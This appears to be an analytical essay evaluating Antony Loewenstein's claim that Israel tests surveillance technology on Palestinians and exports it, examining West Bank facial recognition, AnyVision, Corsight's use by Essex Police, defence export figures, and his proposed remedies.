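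The claim that the technology speeds up crossings has stronger support. Imad Khalil, a Palestinian construction worker, told WLRN that he used to spend two hours in a chaotic crowd at the crossing into Israel. "Today we arrive and we immediately pass," he said. Many other day labourers agreed. Nearly 100,000 labourers crossed each day at the time. But those gates compare a worker's face with the photograph linked to the worker's own card, so their speed isn't evidence that Hebron's residents benefit from a system that searches a database for them on their way home. A faster gate also doesn't make the whole journey quick. In Loewenstein's *Clips from part 1 of my film series The Palestine Laboratory*, someone describes a trip to the office that should take twenty minutes but takes three and a half hours because of the checkpoints.

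The army's main justification is that the systems prevent attacks. *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank* (Levy, 2021) reports that the military called Blue Wolf another step in its war on terror, and that the app compared faces with a database of suspected terrorist operatives. That description does not fit the soldiers' accounts of photographing children and people they did not suspect of anything. The danger is real, and in October 2026 a shooting at a Hebron checkpoint injured five people (*Netanyahu orders West Bank lockdown after Hebron checkpoint shooting*, The National, 2026). One attack cannot show whether facial recognition has prevented others, and the army has not published figures that would. But the lockdown that followed shows that the government still restricts everybody after an attack, however well its databases can identify individuals.

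Loewenstein calls the security reasons Israel gives for refusing permits "usually nonsense" and believes the real purpose is control. He told The Real News that Israeli intelligence looks for secrets, such as an affair or a hidden homosexual relationship, that it can use to blackmail people into informing. Palestinians he spoke to had refused offers to leave Gaza in return for spying. In his book, he quotes the Israeli human rights lawyer Eitay Mack as saying that a state can now stop "the next Nelson Mandela before he even knows he's Nelson Mandela".

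He also argues that the technology does not even provide security. Israel spent billions on walls, drones and surveillance around Gaza, but Hamas still broke through on 7 October 2023. This is a good argument against relying on technology to contain two million people, but a weaker one against identity checks in Hebron, which are meant to catch individuals rather than stop an organised assault.

Soldiers told Breaking the Silence that the commanders who ordered the photographing also told troops to "demonstrate" their presence, an army term for patrols meant to remind people that soldiers are there. If that was the purpose, it did not much matter whom they photographed. Amnesty International accepts that Israel may have designed some of its restrictions for legitimate security reasons, but considers them grossly disproportionate and discriminatory. Amnesty's position is more persuasive than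 Loewenstein's blanket dismissal because it would still hold if the cameras had caught a few attackers.

### Palestinian voices

Zonszein criticises Loewenstein for basing a generalisation about privatisation on a single Palestinian voice. In the introduction to her review, she makes the broader criticism that he should have spoken more to the people under surveillance.

His later work partly addresses this. The third episode of Drop Site News' podcast, which is about privatisation, has four guests, including two Palestinians, Shtaya and Mariam Dawas. The film features Amro and Shtaya. In *Review of Antony Loewenstein's "The Palestine Laboratory"*, Imseis called the Palestinian perspective the film's most valuable element.

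But quoting more people does not by itself support the generalisation. Shtaya studies surveillance for a living and Amro has spent years explaining it to journalists, so neither can show that ordinary Palestinians are unaware of who runs a checkpoint. To show that, Loewenstein would need to ask many people who pass through one whether they know who employs the guards. The commuter with the three-and-a-half-hour journey and the women Goodfriend interviewed at home in Hebron are closer to the kind of witness Zonszein wanted.

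## Whether the technology is tested on Palestinians and then sold abroad

Loewenstein's laboratory argument requires four things to be true of the same technology: the Israeli authorities use it on Palestinians, that use improves it or at least shows buyers that it works, the seller cites that use in its advertising, and somebody abroad buys it. A company can have scanners at a West Bank checkpoint and a customer in Brazil without either having much to do with the other, so evidence for one of these conditions doesn't establish the rest, though people often treat it as if it did.

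Sales of facial recognition are also hard to trace because scanning people's faces leaves no evidence on them, unlike Pegasus, the better-documented export in his book, which leaves traces on the phones it infects.

### AnyVision

The Israeli company AnyVision, which renamed itself Oosto in 2021, looks like the best case for the argument because it confirmed the use and boasted of the sales. In July 2019 the Israeli business newspaper TheMarker reported that AnyVision had two projects with the army, according to The Jewish Independent's *Israeli facial recognition start-up secretly tracking Palestinians* (2019). One involved the face scanners at the crossings into Israel. The other, much more confidential, used cameras deep inside the West Bank to look for potential attackers. WLRN reported that AnyVision confirmed the scanners to NPR, but that neither the company nor Israeli defence officials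 would confirm the cameras.

Microsoft's venture fund owned a stake in AnyVision, which had agreed to follow Microsoft's principles on facial recognition. After the report about hidden cameras, Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate. Holder's team concluded in March 2020 that AnyVision's software ran at the crossings but had never powered a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank. Microsoft decided to sell its stake anyway, saying that a minority investor could not supervise such sensitive technology closely enough. The sale therefore doesn't confirm the report, but an audit commissioned by an investor isn't conclusive evidence about a secret military programme.

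It is unclear whether the crossings improved the software. NPR's reporter pointed out that the faces of the day labourers who cross could help improve it. AnyVision replied that it does not "use customer information/data". Engineers would have to obtain the images and retrain the network on them. The crossings would be an excellent source of training data because every scan comes with an identity card that shows who the person is, but there is no public evidence that the army handed the images over.

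The dates also fit the argument poorly. According to Asia Times, AnyVision's accountant told a conference in June 2019 that the company built a prototype in 2014 and launched its first commercial product three years later. In 2018 its revenue grew sixfold. The army began installing the scanners only late that year, when AnyVision already had a product and a fast-growing business. The confidential project may have started earlier, but its start date is unknown.

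AnyVision's sales presentation, as reporters described it, featured stadiums, casinos and airports. The chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, cited praise from the mayor of Nice. Asked about mass surveillance in the West Bank, Etshtein called it "really a huge dilemma" and said he was the wrong person to ask. A sales agent in Europe told NPR that police in some Scandinavian countries had been considering a purchase but became worried when they read about the West Bank. "It doesn't sound good," the agent said. The technology's use on Palestinians made these potential customers wary, which is the opposite of what Loewenstein's argument predicts. Buyers less troubled by that use may have reacted differently.

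AnyVision said it operated in 43 countries and at more than 350 sites, but it would not name its clients. Etshtein said it sold only to democracies. Operating in a country could mean running a trial or selling through a local reseller, though it seems likely that the company had some foreign business. The AnyVision case is therefore good evidence that the technology was used on Palestinians and fair evidence that it was sold abroad, but little evidence that its use led to the sales.

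### Corsight and the Essex police

Essex Police, a force in south-east England whose records are public, uses software from Corsight AI, an Israeli company founded in 2019. The force hired Digital Barriers, which supplies the software, according to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026). By February 2026 it had scanned about 2.6 million faces in 76 deployments. The scans produced 350 correct alerts and four false ones, and the force made 120 arrests.

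The evidence that Corsight has been used on Palestinians comes mostly from Gaza. According to Byline Times' *Police Force Faces Backlash Over Facial Recognition Technology*, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly used it alongside Google Photos to look for Hamas members and hostages. The article also mentions the West Bank, but its examples are all from Gaza. In *Militarized Industrial Policy and Israeli Surveillance Firms*, a study for the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, Al-Khatib writes that military intelligence uses Corsight to build its databases of Palestinians, and attributes this to Amnesty International. But in its 2023 investigation, Amnesty could not establish who supplied the recognition software for the police cameras in Jerusalem. A link between Corsight and the systems in Hebron remains unproven.

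Reports from Gaza include cases of Corsight's software wrongly flagging civilians as militants, so if the war proved anything about the software, it was unfavourable. Essex Police relied on other evidence when it chose the software. The supplier gave the force test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US Department of Homeland Security, both dating from July 2022, more than a year before the war.

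Essex later commissioned its own test, in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the cameras. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It misidentified only six people, but four of them were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. The force stopped using the system and worked with the software provider to review the results and seek an update. It later said it was ready to resume. The best-documented test of how well Corsight's technology works therefore took place in Essex.

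Al-Khatib finds that Corsight changes its pitch to suit the buyer. To security services, it stresses "military-grade" performance and its staff's background in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. In liberal democracies, it talks about ethics and points to its privacy chief, Tony Porter, formerly Britain's surveillance camera commissioner. The company's press release *Essex Police Recently Deployed Facial Recognition, Leading to 5 Arrests* praises the software's reliability in darkness and bad weather, and quotes Porter on "vast experience with law enforcement agencies worldwide". The term "military-grade" is close to "battle-tested", but it does not mention Palestinians. Salespeople may be more open in private, and a brochure of the kind Loewenstein says he has obtained could show that.

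Corsight reports deployments in more than fifty countries. Some of Al-Khatib's examples are stronger evidence than others. The city of Santa Rosa in the Philippines runs the software on its street cameras, but police in Bogotá ran a pilot, and an Indian state company signed a memorandum of understanding, which is not a sale. Britain may become a bigger market. In March 2025 a national purchasing body named Digital Barriers as one of three suppliers from which police forces can buy live facial recognition (Contracts Finder, 2025). Digital Barriers advertises this as a £20 million framework, but the official notice lists the contract's value as £0, presumably because no force has to buy anything.

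### The Wolf systems and Elbit's towers

No sale of Blue Wolf or Red Wolf to a foreign buyer is known. Amnesty International identified none in its investigation, and Loewenstein named none when he discussed the systems with Hedges. This is not very surprising, because much of the systems' value lies in the army's files on Palestinians, which would be of little use to police in another country. A company could sell the systems' matching software, but outsiders do not know who made it. If it came from a company with customers abroad, Loewenstein would have a much stronger case.

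Other West Bank systems may be closer to a product a company could export. The chief executive of TSG, a Tel Aviv security company, told an Israeli defence website that TSG had built a system for the Defence Ministry to find cars in footage from West Bank roads, and had added facial recognition to it. WLRN reported this but did not mention a foreign buyer.

Loewenstein often compares all this with the surveillance towers that the Israeli arms company Elbit built on the US-Mexico border to watch open country. Nobody disputes this sale, and Loewenstein has seen the towers in Arizona. He told his publisher that Elbit works "extensively across Palestine". That connects the company to the occupation, but to show that Elbit tested the towers on Palestinians, he would need to identify an earlier version and where it stood.

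### A product, expertise or a method

Loewenstein talks about exports in several senses. He means products when he describes sales of the checkpoint software to "countless" countries, or of repressive tools to "over 130 nations". The exports from Hebron that he described to Hedges went only to the rest of the West Bank.

At other times he means expertise. He told his publisher that veterans of Unit 8200 start companies whose surveillance tools reach countries such as Saudi Arabia and Myanmar. The product itself can be new, because the engineers take their knowledge with them when they leave the army. There is decent evidence for this in facial recognition. AnyVision's president had run the Defence Ministry's security department, and Igal Raichelgauz, a co-founder of Corsight, began in Unit 8200. But an engineer who intercepted signals did not necessarily learn anything from Hebron's checkpoints,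 and Israel would probably train such people even without an occupation.

Loewenstein also argues that Israel exports its method of control. He called dehumanisation "an export asset" and wrote that Israel's security industry had "effectively monetized its tools and strategy", a phrase that doesn't distinguish the product from the method. Later, in *The Palestine Laboratory*, the 2025 interview with Hedges, he repeated that Israel sells the idea of getting away with it. Evidence that the method has spread would have to show imitation, such as a government that studied Hebron and then set out to photograph a whole minority.

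Essex shows that a police force abroad can adopt a product without copying how such technology is used on Palestinians. Jennings writes that the force draws up a new watchlist for each operation, limited to people such as suspects, those wanted by the courts and missing persons at risk. It deletes the camera footage within 31 days. Those rules may not be strict enough, but they are far more restrictive than a weekly quota for photographing passers-by.

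### What the export figures count

The figure of 130 countries includes those that bought only missiles, so a narrower count would be more useful. The New Arab, citing data Haaretz obtained through a freedom of information request, reported that intelligence and cyber exports went to 67 countries in 2020 and 83 in 2022. Even this category includes spyware, and the data cover exports the Defence Ministry approved, which may be more than companies sold. The ministry no longer discloses how many countries buy Israeli weapons, according to Calcalist's *The world condemned Israel. Then it bought $19.2 billion of its weapons* (2026).

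Dollar totals are no better as a measure of biometric sales. Defence exports came to $14.8 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The ministry's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026) explains that these figures cover contracts companies reported signing, so they can include a missile system years before it is delivered. Missiles, rockets and air defence made up 29% of the 2025 total, while intelligence, information and cyber systems made up 2%, or about $380 million. Facial recognition has no category of its own. According to Calcalist, three companies, Israel Aerospace Industries, Rafael and Elbit, accounted for 85 to 90% of the total.

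The total may leave out some biometric sales, since face scanners sold to a casino, for example, are probably not defence equipment. Al-Khatib notes that Corsight's parent company, Cortica, is not listed with the ministry's export directorate, and that the Economy Ministry oversees exports of technology with both civilian and military uses.

Loewenstein also cites Israel's rank as the world's eighth-largest arms exporter. That matches the ranking by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, but SIPRI counts major conventional arms, such as aircraft and missiles. He told Hedges that Arab countries were the second-biggest group of buyers in 2024, especially of surveillance technology. The ministry's figures put the Middle East and North Africa third, with 12%, behind Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. They do not show what each region bought.

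### Objections and replies

In October 2023, Loewenstein predicted that the failure of Israel's surveillance around Gaza on 7 October would not put off foreign buyers, though it should have if they care whether a product works. He expected Israel's defence industry to keep growing because many countries still relied on Israeli surveillance, the war in Ukraine was pushing Europeans to buy missile defences, and the West sympathised with Israel after the attack.

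He was right about the total, which was 47% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and he seems to have been right about missile defence. The figures give less support to what he said about surveillance. Intelligence and cyber systems made up 6% of exports in 2022, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2023), and 4% in 2024, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025). Their share fell to 2% in 2025, so contracts in this category roughly halved in value over three years, from about $750 million. However, observation equipment and optics rose from 6% of exports to 22% in 2025, and some of that may be for watching borders or crowds.

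The Israeli government openly markets weapons as proven in use, a claim that is very hard to find for face scanners. The ministry credits the 2025 record partly to "combat-proven" performance, which Calcalist reports military buyers value highly. But much of that combat was not against Palestinians. Loewenstein said in 2023 that the equipment Europeans were buying was all "first developed and tested in Palestine". That cannot be right about Arrow 3, the system Germany bought, which intercepts long-range ballistic missiles. Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 was a far more relevant demonstration of that system.

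Zonszein objects to Loewenstein's focus on Israel. She would have liked more on surveillance as a worldwide problem, and thinks he is more interested in debunking an Israeli myth. She points out that he admits democracies and dictatorships would still want tools like Pegasus if its maker disappeared. That point applies even more to facial recognition, because companies in many countries make it.

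He replies that Western governments punish Chinese surveillance companies while mostly sparing Israeli ones, whose technology he calls "far more ubiquitous around the world than anything China has developed". He gave no figures for this, and it seems doubtful for cameras, since Jerusalem's Old City has dozens of Chinese ones. His better reply is that Israel sets an example for nationalists elsewhere, such as India's governing party, which would justify singling Israel out even if it never exported a camera.

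Israel also buys surveillance technology from abroad, which complicates the claim that it develops its tools by testing them on Palestinians. Jerusalem has Chinese and Dutch cameras, and the army uploaded photographs for use with Amazon's Rekognition. Loewenstein acknowledges this dependence. He told Hedges that Israel "could not survive this system without Silicon Valley help", referring to the AI targeting in Gaza, and argued that the American companies used the war to show what their cloud services could do. They may have done so privately, but Amazon publicly says it cannot see what customers run on its servers, which is hard to reconcile with using the war to advertise them. Rekognition was also on sale years before the army uploaded the photographs.

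### His proposed remedies

Loewenstein wants governments to regulate these tools. He told Hedges that regulation of spyware "just doesn't exist", which is an exaggeration. A 2007 Israeli law requires licences to market and export defence technology, and he discussed the US sanctions on the maker of Pegasus in the same interview. But Israel is loosening its rules. That same month, its Defence Ministry approved simpler licensing for most unclassified products and a longer list of countries where companies can market without a licence, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025). Buyers' own rules can have some effect, as the pause in Essex showed, but the equality duty Essex had to meet concerns how the software treats people in Essex, not what its maker does in Gaza.

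He also wants countries to cancel contracts, as Spain did with about $1 billion worth. He said it was the first time he could remember real concern in the Israeli arms industry. The sum equals about 5% of Israel's defence exports in 2025, a year in which they rose by nearly 30%. Fabian (2026), in *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row*, reported that the value of new European contracts fell by roughly $1.1 billion, but sales to the Asia-Pacific region nearly doubled. Pressure might work better on facial recognition companies, because a police force can easily find other software, while a country that wants to shoot down ballistic missiles has few suppliers to choose from. Within nine months of one newspaper report about AnyVision, potential customers were worried and the company was losing a famous investor.

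His last remedy is to hold technology companies liable in court. He told Hedges that those supplying cloud services for the war in Gaza, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Palantir, are "legally liable. No question about that". Their liability is open to question, however, because it depends partly on what each company knew and how much its services contributed. Amazon could argue that it did not know, though the leaked documents reportedly show that the army told it about the upload. Loewenstein did not extend the claim to Hebron, where a lawyer would first have to find out which company supplies the software.
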